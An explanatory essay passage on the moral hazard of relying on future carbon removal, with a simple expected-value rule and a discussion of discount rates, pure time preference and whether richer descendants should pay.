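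If people expect a later generation to remove their CO2, they may emit more of it now. In *Why cutting emissions still matters more than ever*, Wouter Peeters warns of this moral hazard and argues that there is no realistic or just alternative to rapid, deep emission cuts. *Geoengineering* extends the concern to carbon removal, but notes that emissions can rise for many other reasons.

Oil companies, for example, can inject CO2 into an old oil field to push out more oil. Literary Hub's *Carbon Offsetting is Not Going to Save the Planet* describes how the oil executive Vicki Hollub hopes to use direct air capture to keep American wells productive for longer. The CO2 could stay underground, but burning the extra oil would cancel some or all of the benefit.

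Evidence about ordinary people is less worrying. Segall and Margetts report that surveys on solar geoengineering often find no change in support for cutting emissions and sometimes find an increase. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that researchers have studied individuals more than governments. The effect on governments matters most because they can write removals that may never happen into their official plans.

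A simple rule shows when such promises do harm. Let *R* be the amount of CO2 that a plan promises to remove, *E* the extra emissions that the promise causes, and *p* the chance that the removal happens. On average, the plan lowers CO2 only if

*p* × *R* > *E*

Suppose a promise to remove 300 billion tonnes of CO2 leads people to emit an extra 100 billion. The plan then helps only if the chance of the removal happening is more than one in three. This calculation assumes that either all of the removal happens or none does, and it ignores the damage the extra CO2 does while it is in the air.

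Carbon removal is slow, so the prospect of it should not make delay in cutting emissions attractive. Ten more years of emissions at the present rate would take 43 years to remove at a net 10 billion tonnes a year, and net removal could begin only after the world had reached net zero.

### Should richer descendants do the work?

Later generations may be much richer and have better technology, which seems a good reason to let them pay. Economists include this idea in the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. A standard formula is

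discount rate = *δ* + *ηg*

- *δ* is pure time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- *η* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

Suppose consumption grows by 1% a year and *η* is 1. With no pure time preference, the discount rate is 1%, and $1 trillion of damage in 200 years counts as about $137 billion today. With a pure time preference of 2%, the rate is 3% and the same damage counts as $2.7 billion, which makes the case for preventing it about 50 times weaker.

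Halstead sees no compelling argument for giving future people's welfare less weight, and favours a pure time preference of zero. That position is more defensible, because a child's death in a flood in 2226 is as bad as one today. It can still be reasonable to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. If that chance is 0.1% a year, benefits 200 years away keep 82% of their value.

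The argument from growing wealth is stronger, but it relies on averages. Wealth in Germany in 2150 will not compensate a farmer in Bangladesh unless someone transfers the money. Halstead points out that many poor countries have rarely had sustained improvements in living standards, and that climate change could leave a significant share of them worse off than today. These countries have also done least to cause the problem, which MacAskill calls a "colossal injustice" in a passage quoted by Crooked Timber.

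There is still a reasonable case for postponing much of the spending on removal. *Remediation and Geoengineering*, a textbook chapter, suggests that spending billions on research now may be better than spending trillions on plants that could soon be out of date. Money set aside now could grow until it was needed, but only if later governments left it alone. But somebody still has to build the early plants that bring costs down.

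This case for waiting does not apply to cutting emissions. A richer society could later pay for more carbon removal, but it could not bring back an extinct species or prevent sea-level rise that had already happened. It might not be able to buy enough safe carbon storage either.

It also assumes that later generations will be richer. If a collapse made people poorer, *g* would be negative and the formula would give their losses more weight than ours. If consumption fell by 1% a year for 200 years, $1 trillion of damage at the end would count as more than $7 trillion today. Those descendants would have the strongest claim to our help and be the least able to remove the carbon themselves.
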